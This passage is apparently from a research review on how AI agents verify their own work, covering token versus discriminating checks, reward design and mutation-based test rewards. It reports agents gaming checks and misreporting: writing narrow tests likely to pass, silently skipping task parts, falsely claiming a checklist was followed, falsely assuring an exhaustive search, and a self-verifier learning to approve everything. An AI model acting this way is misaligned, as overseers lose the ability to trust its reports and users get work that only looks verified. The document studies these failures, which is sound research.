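The researchers also sent the message after correct submissions, which they chose at random. About 98% of these repair rounds left the code passing, so the two models in this test rarely broke correct code after a rejection. Repairs did cause some regressions in the main experiment, where the share of chains in which a previously passing test later broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

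The amount of detail in the message also mattered. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the bare rejection over eight rounds raised the share of failures repaired from 30% to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of bare rejection. An evaluator who inserts only the word "fail" may underestimate how strongly an agent responds to a normal test report. The messages in this experiment came from outside the agent, and agents may give more or less weight to their own tests.

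Scoring what an agent does with a result is safer than scoring what it writes about the result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents sometimes questioned a corrupted result in their reasoning but passed it on to the user without a warning. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), even after judging five search results in a row to be useless, small models stopped searching and answered on at most 3% of questions in the main tests.

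### What agents conclude from a pass

An agent can read a passing result correctly and still conclude too much from it. Gao, whose study of the Django flush repair appeared earlier, tested this with two models and 16 finished checks. Each model assessed every check under four conditions, with the record complete or missing and the problem description shown or withheld, for a total of 128 cases. The models had to report the facts, give a verdict on the check, and claim no more than the evidence allowed.

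The models delivered verdicts in 122 of the 128 cases, and all were correct. However, 16 of these answers misreported facts and 11 others claimed more than the evidence supported, so only 95 of the 128 cases met the full standard. Some of the 16 may also have overclaimed, which puts the share of delivered answers that overclaimed between 9% and 22%. This range only roughly indicates how often a model treats passing a narrow check as proof that a task is done, because the answers include cases with no record of the check.

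Gao also examined 118 attempts by two small open-weight models to repair 31 problems. An attempt counted as complete if the agent edited the code, declared it fixed, and two named checks passed on the final version. Of the 118 attempts, 33 were complete. Further tests exposed a fault in at least seven of these, across three problems. Two were the flush repairs. Four more made the same faulty patch to pytest, a Python testing tool. The patch changed a function that retrieves recorded warnings, so that a request for any warning no longer found one of a more specific type. It passed both named checks but failed the project's broader tests.

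In another attempt, the agent's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start, so neither check ran, but the agent still claimed a fix. Gao selected problems where such things could happen, so seven in 33 is not an estimate for ordinary repairs.

### Requiring or removing the check

The most direct way to measure a check's value is to randomly assign agents to do the same tasks with or without it, then compare how often the final work is right. This comparison includes any harm the check does, since an agent can respond to a false alarm by breaking correct work. The earlier experiment, in which agents were told either to write tests or not to, used this design and found little change in the number of issues solved.

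Agents told to check their work and agents told not to need the same amount of computation. Otherwise, a gain may come from the extra time rather than from checking, since the agent could have spent that time on a second attempt. The bigger danger is that the instructions may not control whether agents check. Agents told to check may ignore the instruction or follow it superficially, and agents told not to test may check their work in some other way.

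#### One program under 26 prompts

Dan Luu's *agentic testing* (2026) shows how far an agent's behaviour can depart from its instructions. Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstd, a data compression format, in the programming language Rust. One condition used a base prompt unchanged, and 25 others added a short passage to it. Most of these additions named a testing method or tool, such as mutation testing, fuzzing (running a program on randomised inputs) or a program for checking mathematical proofs. Four further conditions supplied a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent could open. Each condition had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at a very high setting. The main measure was the share of runs whose program passed every hidden test.

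Luu registered six predictions beforehand and later judged all of them correct:

| Prediction | Confidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development (writing tests before the code) will do worse | 55% | It ranked near the bottom |
| Formal methods, which use mathematical proofs or models, will not do better | 52% | Most ranked below the plain prompt, two above it |
| "Make no mistakes" will not beat the plain prompt | 95% | It scored slightly higher, but the agents behaved the same |
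| A popular Rust testing skill will not do better | 65% | It scored almost as well as the plain prompt |
| The official skill for Hegel, a tool that generates test inputs, will not do better | 65% | It scored slightly worse than naming Hegel alone and cost more |
| Trail of Bits' testing skill will not do better | 55% | It scored below average, and only 108 of 160 agents opened it |

The predictions set no threshold for doing better, so the results for formal methods and "Make no mistakes" took some judgment to score.

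The plain prompt did well above average, and only eight of the other 29 conditions ranked higher. Agents asked for mutation testing rarely did it. They generally wrote ordinary tests and changed the code in a few places, so this condition's low ranking is not evidence against the method. Differential testing, which compares separate implementations of the same program, had the same problem. None of the 160 agents wrote two full versions, and those that duplicated smaller parts often put the same bug in both.

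Only ten of the 160 agents told to use fuzzing did it properly, by generating random inputs with a valid structure, but five of those ten found real bugs.

Another prompt asked agents to audit their code. Of 160 agents, 152 did so, and 151 reported a problem and changed the code. Yet on average their programs were about as good as those written under the plain prompt. Many agents made the same mistake in the audit that they had made in the code.

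Luu's own short skill, which told agents to identify likely bugs and design checks for them, scored highest. But one agent with this skill correctly identified the order of a stream of bits as a risk, then tested the program on a sequence that reads the same in both directions, so the program passed even though it had the order backwards.

The ranking is less reliable than these observations. If about half of the runs in a condition succeed, two conditions can easily differ by 15 percentage points at one effort setting by chance. Luu warns against reading much into the order, published the scores only as a graph, and left out most of the experimental details. The main experiment covers only one program and one model. Luu's later version, *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, reports similar results from 40 runs per condition on IMAP, an email protocol.

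An evaluator should compare all the agents assigned to each condition, including those that didn't follow the instruction, and report separately how many followed it. Dropping the agents that didn't could bias the comparison. In the Rust skill condition, 16 agents ignored the skill or opened it late, and all 16 wrote perfect programs. Excluding them makes the skill look worse than the plain prompt, but they may have had an easier run for some other reason.

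### Reasoning models that recheck their answers

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can count the rechecks and see whether each one changed the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every point where the working reached a possible answer, and treated everything after the first one as reflection.

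More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems. Stopping the models' working early cut the text by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, so the later text had some value.

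Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less correction. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers after giving them, all by changing the format rather than the reasoning. QwQ, another open model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself, cut off its working after the first wrong answer, and prompted it to consider why it had failed and try a different strategy. The model then solved 43 of them. This result can't be credited to the deeper reflection without knowing how many of the 62 a plain second attempt would have solved. Because every first answer was wrong, the experiment also couldn't measure how often the same prompt turns a right answer into a wrong one.

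Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) illustrate another problem with such comparisons in *Illusions of reflection*. They asked eight models to write trick questions, reflect on the ones that failed, and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it couldn't have fallen, because the models replaced only the questions that had failed. In 97 of 120 cases, a model repeated the kind of error it had made the first time, which suggests that much of the gain came from having another try.

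All these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirm earlier work, but its four models are from the same period. Suppressing rechecks that seemed unnecessary cut the text by up to 20.3% with similar accuracy. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that self-monitoring was more common in correct solutions from the somewhat newer MiniMax-M2, although this doesn't show that self-monitoring made the solutions correct.

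More recent agents that can run commands gain much more after their first answer. For the ten models that Luo and colleagues tested in 2026, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Running a program gives an agent new information, which rereading its own work does not. Multiplying the rates given earlier for wrong first solutions (68%), errors exposed (61%) and errors repaired (49%) suggests that checks account for roughly 21 of those points. This isn't a causal estimate, because Luo and colleagues didn't test the agents without the checks.

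### When there was nothing to correct

A check that changes nothing may still be sound, because the work may already have been right. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems on the first attempt and rechecks each answer four times. A perfect checker would correct the 20 wrong answers on the first recheck and confirm every answer after that, so 380 of the 400 rechecks (95%) would change nothing. High confirmation rates in reasoning models therefore do not prove that the models check poorly. The share of wrong answers that a model corrects is a much better measure of its checking.

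Planted faults settle the matter because the evaluator knows that the work is wrong. If the agent then reports the wrong total as often with its check as without it, the check is doing nothing about that fault. This requires four groups of runs, with and without the fault and with and without the check. The figures below are invented:

| Final answers that are right | With the check | Without the check |
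|---|---|---|
| Fault planted | 70% | 25% |
| No fault planted | 94% | 96% |

The check gains 45 percentage points on faulty work and loses two on correct work. If G is the gain, L the loss and w the share of ordinary work that is wrong before the check, then

net benefit = wG − (1 − w)L.

The check adds about 12 points if 30% of the work is wrong, but only 0.4 points if 5% is wrong. An experiment on ordinary tasks would almost certainly miss a gain that small, so an evaluator who required or removed the check only on easy tasks could wrongly conclude that it was useless. The calculation assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to find and repair as the agent's real mistakes.

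*When Tools Lie* combines planted faults and checking in this way, using 31 mathematics problems and at most one corrupted tool result per trial. Some agents had no checking step, some had to reconsider their work, and others could choose to use a checker. Corrupted results did the most damage to agents with no checking step and substantially less to those that had to reconsider. The experiment also measured how often agents wrongly distrusted correct results. Because the set-ups differed in both the kind of check and whether it was compulsory, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a check's quality from that of the agent's willingness to use it.

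## What agents learn when signs of checking are rewarded

Developers can try to make an agent check its work more often by rewarding it for checking. The grader that assigns the reward, usually a program or another language model, can easily detect that the agent ran a test or wrote that it had verified the result, but determining whether the test could have failed takes much more work.

The *display hypothesis* is that if a grader sees the signs of checking but not whether the check could fail, training favours the step that produces those signs with the least effort. An agent could end up running token checks this way without intending to deceive anyone.

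### A bonus that can't tell checks apart

Suppose an agent earns a task reward of 1 for correct work and a bonus of 0.20 for any visible check. Checking also has a cost, such as a penalty for long runs. The figures in this example are invented:

| | No check | Token check | Discriminating check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a visible check | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Increase in expected task reward | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
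| Cost | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| **Net** | **0** | **0.19** | **0.15** |

The bonus makes the token check the most rewarding option. Without it, the discriminating check would lower the reward by 0.05 and the token check by 0.01, so the agent would do best not to check at all.

If g is the increase in expected task reward, c_d the cost of the discriminating check and c_t the cost of the token check, the discriminating check pays more when

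g > c_d − c_t.

The bonus doesn't appear in this condition because both checks earn it. A larger bonus makes the agent more likely to check, but not more likely to choose the better check. Any one of these changes would reverse the order:

- The discriminating check raises the expected task reward by more than 0.09, instead of 0.05.
- The discriminating check costs less than 0.06, instead of 0.10.
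- The token check costs more than 0.05, instead of 0.01.
- The grader refuses the bonus to more than 20% of token checks and still pays for every discriminating one.

The first change depends on how often the agent's work is wrong. In the earlier invented example, a check gained 45 percentage points on faulty work and lost two on correct work. That check raises the expected task reward by 0.05 when about 15% of the work is wrong, and by more than 0.09 only when over 23% is wrong. As an agent improves, discriminating checks have fewer errors to catch, so the token check becomes relatively more attractive.

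A real grader will also reject some good checks. If it rejects a share d of token checks and a share e of discriminating ones, a discriminating check has the higher expected reward when 0.20 × (d − e) is greater than 0.04, so d must exceed e by more than 20 percentage points. The size of the bonus matters here, because doubling it from 0.20 to 0.40 would halve the required difference to 10 points.

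### When training pays for appearances

The most direct evidence that rewarding a visible sign can ruin the work uses the length of an answer as the sign, not checking. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems. Their method samples eight answers to each problem, gives each answer an *advantage*, and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely:

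advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

One training run rewarded only right answers. The others added a second advantage term, either for length or for reasoning quality, as judged by another language model. The table gives the percentage of competition problems solved on OlympiadBench.

| What training rewarded | Best result | Result at the end |
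|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Right answers, plus length among all answers | 43.1 | 1.7 |
| Right answers, plus length among right answers | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Right answers, plus quality of reasoning among right answers | 50.0 | 49.7 |

When wrong answers could also earn the advantage for length, the model ended up solving almost nothing, even though training still rewarded right answers. Limiting the advantage to right answers prevented most of the damage.

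The same limit would help less with token checks. Suppose the agent in the numerical example gets its bonus of 0.20 only if its work is right. The discriminating check makes the work right 5 percentage points more often, so it adds 0.01 to the expected bonus. This narrows the token check's lead from 0.04 to 0.03 but doesn't reverse it. The limit stops the agent from earning the bonus with wrong work, but it doesn't reward choosing a check that can fail.

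Judging the quality of the reasoning can also fail when it is the only reward. In another run, Tan and colleagues rewarded each solution only with the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy first rose to 44.0%. The answers then became much longer, and accuracy later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 training steps, while the judge's score rose to its maximum. On one number theory problem, all three sampled answers began with the right problem, then moved to the same unrelated exercise about vectors and gave a neat solution to it. The judge had a reference solution but evidently still gave high scores to solutions of the wrong problem.

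#### More visible verification

The successful method, which rewarded both right answers and good reasoning, also made the model verify its answers more visibly. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of this model's answers contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% for the model rewarded only for right answers.

These figures don't measure whether the steps could have caught an error. In one printed example, the model solves an equation, gets x = 9, and substitutes it back in. This check could have caught an error, because a wrong value such as 8 would not have satisfied the equation.

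Substitution can't detect every error, though. Another problem is to count the pairs of positive whole numbers that satisfy x² − 8x + y² + 4y = 5. The model trained only on right answers found all four pairs but rejected (1, 2) for a nonsensical reason and answered three. If it had substituted the remaining pairs into the equation, all three would have passed even though the answer was wrong. A tally of verification steps would count this check and the one for x = 9 equally.

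The judge's instructions asked for correct, clearly demonstrated steps and didn't mention verification. For 332 correct answers from the untrained model, the judge's scores averaged 0.88 for those with verification phrases and 0.84 for those without. Human reviewers' scores averaged 0.86 and 0.83, so the gap was only slightly larger for the judge than for people.

Even a small difference in scores can have a large effect in this kind of training. If all eight answers to a problem are right, they all get the same reward for correctness, so that reward gives none of them an advantage. Only the judge's scores then separate the answers, and dividing by their standard deviation makes a small gap count as much as a large one. Late in training, about 70% of the groups had enough right answers for the judge's scores to matter, up from about 30% at the start. An agent that nearly always succeeds will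 therefore learn mainly from whatever else is graded, which may include signs of checking.

### A verifier that learned to approve

Training can also weaken a check directly if the agent's own verdict determines its reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow detailed instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points without using a certain word. They turned each request into a checklist and rewarded the model for the share of items its response met. In one version, the model also judged its own responses against the checklist.

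This let the model raise its reward either by writing better responses or by becoming a more lenient judge. In the version without safeguards, the measured reward rose while accuracy on a separate test with exact rules fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves nearly everything. They infer this cause from the rising reward and falling accuracy.

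A verifier that approves everything is only a token check, because it catches no faults. This experiment didn't offer a bonus for visible checking, so it tests a related mechanism, but in both cases weakening the check is an easy way to raise the reward.

Two comparisons suggest that the decline came from the verifier changing during training. When the researchers used the original model as a fixed verifier, accuracy was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%. When they used a stronger outside model, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy reached 84.2% after 500 steps. The original model may have been too weak a verifier to raise accuracy, but keeping it fixed didn't cause the same decline.

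The researchers then stabilised self-verification by training the model on examples with known verdicts, adding examples from its own recent work, and penalising it for approving items in responses that had failed overall. With these safeguards and several votes on each item, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest improvement over the starting point but well below the result with the outside verifier.

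Their measurements of outside verifiers also show that GPT-OSS-20B distinguished good work from bad much better when it judged one requirement at a time. It accepted 87.3% of the requirements that the response met and 28.3% of those it didn't, a difference of 59 percentage points. When it judged a whole response at once, it accepted 47.7% of the good responses and 33.8% of the bad ones, a difference of 14 points. In the numerical example, a grader needs a difference of more than 20 points between the two kinds of check. Recognising token checks is a different task and may be harder, but these results suggest asking the grader specific questions about each check instead of whether the agent verified its work well.

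### Rewarding an agent for when it looks

The opposite danger is that a reward for looking at the evidence leads an agent to look when it doesn't need to. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a model to judge whether another agent had completed a task on a computer. The judge sees the last few screenshots and can send a second model, the probe, to inspect the computer for missing evidence. Its reward depends on its verdict and on whether it used the probe:

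| Final verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Using the probe reduces both the reward for a right verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. If the judge is right with probability p, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without the probe and p − 0.3 if it uses the probe but learns nothing. An uninformative probe therefore raises the expected reward only when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At 50%, the expected reward rises from 0.15 to 0.20, so this scheme can still reward uninformative checks when the judge is very unsure.

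A useful probe increases the judge's expected reward in more cases. If the judge would be right 70% of the time from the screenshots alone, using the probe increases its expected reward if it raises the chance of a right verdict above 79%. The scheme therefore gives the judge a reason to use the probe when it expects to learn enough, and to skip it otherwise.

The trained judge did seem to look for evidence more purposefully. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, 61.9% of the probe's actions were aimed at relevant evidence when the trained judge gave the instructions, compared with 47.6% when an untrained GPT-5.4 did. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% to 5.5%. Wang and colleagues also used the trained judge to score another agent during that agent's training. The judge sent the probe in 4.28% of cases, compared with 5.70% for the same model without the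 judge training, and agreed with the official result more often (81.4% against 77.8%).

The experiments don't show how much of this came from the part of the reward that depends on probing. The researchers varied the stage of training, the number of probing rounds and the size of the probe, but they didn't remove that part. The judge's reward also depended on the true outcome of each task, so the judge couldn't do well merely by appearing thorough.

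### Raising a score by claiming less

An agent can also make its checks look better by reporting fewer of them. Suppose a grader averages the usefulness scores of the checks an agent lists. If four of eight checks each score 0.02 and the others score zero, the average is 0.01. Leaving the four useless checks off the list doubles the average without improving the work.

*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies this problem in an agent that designs machine-learning programs and explains its choices. The verifier tests each claim by reversing it. If the agent claims that a column of data matters, the verifier removes the column and measures how much accuracy drops. The score is essentially the average drop over all claims, so the agent can raise it by leaving out a claim whose reversal doesn't lower accuracy.

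The agent didn't learn to make fewer claims by itself. The researchers increased the weight of the verifier's score until, on two datasets, its average contribution was about 42 and 64 times the normal variation in accuracy. The number of claims still showed no significant downward trend. When they explained the scoring rule and told the agent to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets.

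An incentive therefore isn't enough if the agent never finds the behaviour that exploits it. The result is weak evidence against the display hypothesis, though. The experiment didn't include the number of claims in its feedback, allowed at most 38 proposals per search, and didn't train the model's weights. Reinforcement learning usually involves far more attempts, and token checks are common enough that an agent wouldn't have to invent them.

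In the same study, when the agent could test claims before submitting them, the share of its tested claims that passed on one dataset of credit applicants rose from 40% to 50%. But the verifier's score on data held back from the search fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Anyone looking only at the pass rate would have thought the explanations had improved. Lee and colleagues warn that special scoring rules for small programs may explain part of the fall.

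### What users and developers have seen

These experiments used small models or narrow tasks. Reports on more capable models describe behaviour that fits the display hypothesis, but they can't establish that training caused it.

In the Redwood Research essay mentioned earlier, Ryan Greenblatt argues that training rewards *apparent* success on tasks that are hard to grade. The models in question, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, are now several releases old. The table separates the observations from the guesses about their causes:

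| Observation | Conjecture |
|---|---|
| Agents avoided testing whole programs, even on request, and wrote narrow tests that were likely to pass | Failing tests went with low rewards during training, so agents learned to avoid failures while appearing to test |
| Agents skipped difficult parts of a task without saying so | Training rewarded them for leaving out parts that might visibly fail |
| Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text | Training penalised long runs or cut them off |

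Greenblatt is less confident about the first observation than about the others, and also suspects that the agents had poor judgement about how to test software.

In one anecdote, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed, but this was only a token check because they still ran the old code and couldn't show whether the new code worked.

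In another case, Greenblatt tried to enforce checking by letting the agent stop only after it stated that it had finished the task and gone through an entire checklist. The agent sometimes stated this when it was clearly untrue. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. This shows that an agent can give a required sign of checking without doing the check, although the requirement here was part of the agent's instructions and not a reward during training.

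The conjecture about failing tests adds another penalty to the numerical example. Suppose a discriminating check raises a false alarm in 10% of runs, and each visible failure reduces the agent's reward by 0.30. The net reward for that check falls from 0.15 to 0.12. The token check never fails, so it still earns 0.19. A grader that penalises every failing test would therefore encourage tests that can't fail.

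OpenAI describes a model that reasoned explicitly about maximising its reward and wanting to "pass", which is some evidence that an agent can take the grader into account. The company warns that a model that behaves well mainly because it believes someone is monitoring it may stop doing so when it believes no one is. An agent that had learned to check its work for the grader's benefit could likewise stop checking, but OpenAI's description doesn't establish that the model's checks were for show.

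Halstead and Westover give an example of false assurance in a discussion of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which include o3. They gave a model some code with a number to factor and a comment implying that the number was prime. The model consistently failed to find any factors, yet often assured the user that it hadn't skipped any steps. Removing the comment hardly changed its answers, but it made false claims of an exhaustive search much less common, so the assurance evidently depended on more than how the search had gone. The comment may have made the model more confident of its answer and therefore more willing to vouch for the search. We can't tell from this comparison whether training had rewarded such assurances.

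### Other explanations for token checks

Agents could run token checks for at least three other reasons, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rewards for signs of checking | Token checks become more common after training with such a reward, especially where good checks are expensive |
| Limited skill | Checks stay weak even when the agent has enough time and loses reward for every fault it misses |
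| Imitation of people | The model's checks are just as weak before reinforcement learning |
| Penalties for length | Checks of every kind become shorter or rarer, including those a grader would notice |

Some checks are weak because the agents have limited skill. The TestSuiteBench agents, for example, missed many faults even though they knew their tests would be run against mutants.

Models could plausibly learn to write weak tests by imitation before any reinforcement learning begins, because they learn from large amounts of human code, which includes poor tests. People wrote the Jaxen test described earlier, which had no assertions about the parser's results. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the weakness was already there.

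Rewarding visible checking may push an agent towards token checks, and penalising long runs may add to that push. In the numerical example, doubling the penalty for all checking reduces the net reward for a discriminating check from 0.15 to 0.05, but the token check still earns 0.18.

### When checking becomes real

Rewards can also produce better checking, even when they don't mention it. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares copies of a small model after reinforcement learning on different kinds of task. Each copy then judged whether its own solutions were right, with its full reasoning available. The scores average four benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and following instructions:

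| Training | Judging score | Share of its own solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 58.5% |
| Tasks that require tools | 91.1 | 62.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 69.1% |
| All five kinds of task together | 58.1 | 72.9% |

Each copy judged different solutions, so its judging score should be compared with the last column. If the judging score is the percentage of right verdicts, a model that approves everything gets a score equal to its share of right solutions. The copy trained to use tools scored far higher than that, and its judging score rose from the original model's by more than the last column changed. It had evidently become better at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones.

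Its training rewarded task success, not visible checks. The researchers suggest that the model learned to examine results because each step depended on what a tool had returned. An unnoticed error early in such a task can make every later step wrong, so a good check may raise the expected task reward by much more than the 0.05 in the numerical example. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

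Training on all five kinds of task together had the opposite effect, although it included the tool tasks and made the model better at solving problems. The model scored 58.1, which is lower than it would have scored by approving everything, so excessive approval can't be the whole explanation. Training that improves a model's work doesn't necessarily improve its judgement of that work. The study measured only whether models could judge finished solutions, not whether they would check their work without being asked.

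The probe in Wang and colleagues' study offers more direct evidence of useful checking. When they prevented the trained judge from using it, the judge's agreement with the official result fell from 82.0% to 74.1%. Some of the drop may have come from cases where the judge couldn't reach a verdict without more evidence, but the probe was providing needed information in those cases too.

### An experiment that would test the display hypothesis

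None of these studies both rewarded visible checking and used planted faults to measure whether the checks had improved. The evidence that such rewards teach agents to run superficial checks is therefore indirect.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards. One group would be rewarded only for correct work. A second would also get a bonus for any step that a grader recognised as a check. A third would get the bonus instead for something visible but unrelated to checking, such as a progress note, to show whether any extra reward has the same effect. Each group would need several training runs, because runs with identical rewards can turn out differently.

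The evaluator would then give every trained model the same finished work, half of it with a held-out fault, and ask it to complete the job. The request shouldn't mention checking or the bonus. The evaluator would record how often each model ran a visible check, how often its checks exposed the planted fault, and how often they raised a false alarm on the clean controls.

The results could look like these invented figures:

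| | Runs with a visible check | Faults exposed when the agent checked | Faults exposed in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct work only | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Bonus for visible checks | 95% | 25% | 24% |

The bonus would have slightly increased the total number of faults exposed but halved the success rate of the checks. An evaluator would therefore call the training a success if they reported only the total (last column) and a failure if they reported only the success rate (middle column).

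The lower success rate wouldn't by itself show that the checks had become worse, because agents without the bonus might check only when a fault is easy to spot, while agents with the bonus also check the harder cases. The evaluator can test this by asking both groups to check every item in a second round and comparing their results on the same faults. If the agents with the bonus do as well as the others when asked to check but worse when not asked, they still know how to check well but have learned to put in less effort on their own.

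Varying the numbers in the reward would test the display hypothesis more sharply. If the hypothesis is right, a larger bonus should make agents check more often but not better. Making good checks easier to run, for example by speeding up the test suite, should shift agents from superficial checks to ones that can tell correct code from faulty code. If agents keep running superficial checks even when good ones take almost no extra effort, earlier habits or a lack of skill would be a more likely explanation than the bonus.

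## Using detected faults as the reward

A developer can reward an agent for catching faults instead of for visibly checking its work. The training program plants a known fault in some of the tasks and gives a bonus only if the agent catches it. A check done only for show can't earn this bonus, because it passes even when the work is faulty.

Suppose, as before, that a discriminating check costs 0.10 and raises the expected task reward by 0.05, while a token check costs 0.01 and adds nothing. The developer plants a fault in half of the tasks and pays 0.40 for each one caught, and a discriminating check catches 80% of them. These figures are also invented:

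| | No check | Token check | Discriminating check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bonus for caught faults | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.16 |
| Increase in expected task reward | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Cost | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| **Net** | **0** | **−0.01** | **0.11** |

The token check was 0.04 ahead under the bonus for visible checks, but when detected faults are the reward, it is 0.12 behind and worse than not checking at all.

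Let p be the share of tasks with a planted fault, h the share of those faults that the check catches, and B the bonus. With g and c_d as before, the discriminating check beats no check when

phB + g > c_d.

A larger B favours better checks because B stays in this condition, whereas the bonus for visible checks dropped out of the earlier one. With B at 0.40, the developer must plant faults in more than about 16% of tasks. If only 5% of tasks contained a fault, B would have to exceed 1.25, more than the agent earns for correct work. Training therefore needs either many more faults than ordinary work contains or a very large bonus for each one detected.

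### Credit for newly killed mutants

When the task is to write tests, mutants can serve as the planted faults. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write Python tests this way. Before training, the model tended to repeat itself. When it wrote 20 tests for a problem, the first five typically achieved over 85% of the final mutation score. MIST-RL therefore scores the tests one at a time:

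1. The model sees a problem, its correct solution and the tests it has written so far, and writes another test.
2. The training program runs the test on the correct solution. If the test fails, the model gets a penalty.
3. If the test passes, the program runs it on the mutants that no earlier test has killed.
4. The model earns a reward for each new kill, plus a small amount for specific assertions such as exact comparisons.
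5. If the test kills nothing new, the model loses 0.5 × e^(t/10), where t is the test's position in the suite. This is 0.55 for the first test and 1.36 for the tenth.
6. The program adds up these amounts, divides by the square root of the number of tests, and compares the result with those of seven other suites for the same problem.

Here is how this would work on the refund function and its eight mutants, assuming that the function is correct:

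| Test, in order | Mutants it can kill | New kills | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, expects 100 | 2 | 2 | Reward |
| Day 45, expects 50 | 3 | 2 | Reward |
| Day 50, expects 50 | 3 | 0 | Penalty of 0.67 |
| Day 90, expects 0 | 3 | 1 | Reward |
| Day 60, expects 50 | 4 | 1 | Reward |
| Day 20, expects 50 | – | – | Penalty, because the correct refund is 100 |

The test at day 50 would look useful on its own, but it only repeats the work of the test at day 45.

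MIST-RL also filters the mutants to exclude equivalent ones, for example by checking that a changed constant has a new value. To save time, it then keeps only "vulnerable" mutants, which the paper defines partly as those that a simple test can kill. Taken literally, this would discard the hard mutants whose detection the method is supposed to reward, but the description is too brief to tell whether it does.

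On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, training raised the mutation score from 45.5% to 74.0% and reduced the average suite from 7.6 tests to 6.1. When the researchers rewarded repeated kills as well as new ones, the score was 65.1%, so most of the gain didn't depend on rewarding only new kills. Removing the penalty for redundant tests left the score high but more than doubled suite length.

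In one problem, a function decides whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant skips rotations by exactly one place. The untrained model tested lists that needed no rotation or a rotation by two, so the mutant survived. The trained model killed the mutant by testing the list [2, 1], which needs a rotation by one.

The improvement was much smaller on real mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had another model write ten programs for each of 164 problems and used the tests to pick the best one. The trained model's tests led to a correct program for 48.8% of the problems, compared with 45.7% for the untrained model's tests, a difference of five problems. With 20 programs per problem, the difference was two. These results also depend on how many of the programs are correct, so the gains can't be compared directly with the 28.5-point rise in mutation score, but they suggest that the rise overstates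 the practical benefit.

### Dividing the credit within a test suite

MIST-RL can credit each test separately because the model writes them in separate steps. A model that writes the whole suite at once normally gets a single reward, which doesn't show which tests were useful. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) solves this by working out afterwards which test killed each mutant.

The model writes eight suites for the same function. Each suite gets a quality score:

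quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the correct program + 0.8 × mutation score.

The researchers left coverage out of the reward because a model could raise it with tests that only check that a result exists. A suite earns a further bonus unless another suite in the group has at least the same quality with no more tests, and is better on at least one of the two. This rewards short suites without fixing in advance how many mutants an extra test has to kill.

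The method then divides credit among the tests, crediting each mutant to the first test that kills it. The researchers wanted the order to matter because this encourages the model to put its best tests first. Suppose three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. Their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, with a mean of 0.14. Subtracting the mean and halving the result gives +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. The training program adds each amount to the advantage of that test's text, so the model becomes more likely to write tests like the first one.

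They trained a four-billion-parameter model on about 10,500 Python functions and compared it with the same model trained with their own version of MIST-RL. The table gives the percentage of faults that the first five tests caught. The last two columns show the percentage of tests that passed on the correct program.

| Benchmark | Untrained | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto | Valid tests, MIST-RL | Valid tests, Ockhamareto |
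|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnLeakedTestBench | 14.5 | 31.3 | 49.9 | 72.7 | 68.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1 | 74.5 | 81.6 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| MBPP+ | 58.5 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| CodeContests | 11.6 | 32.4 | 44.6 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 85.0 | 57.6 |

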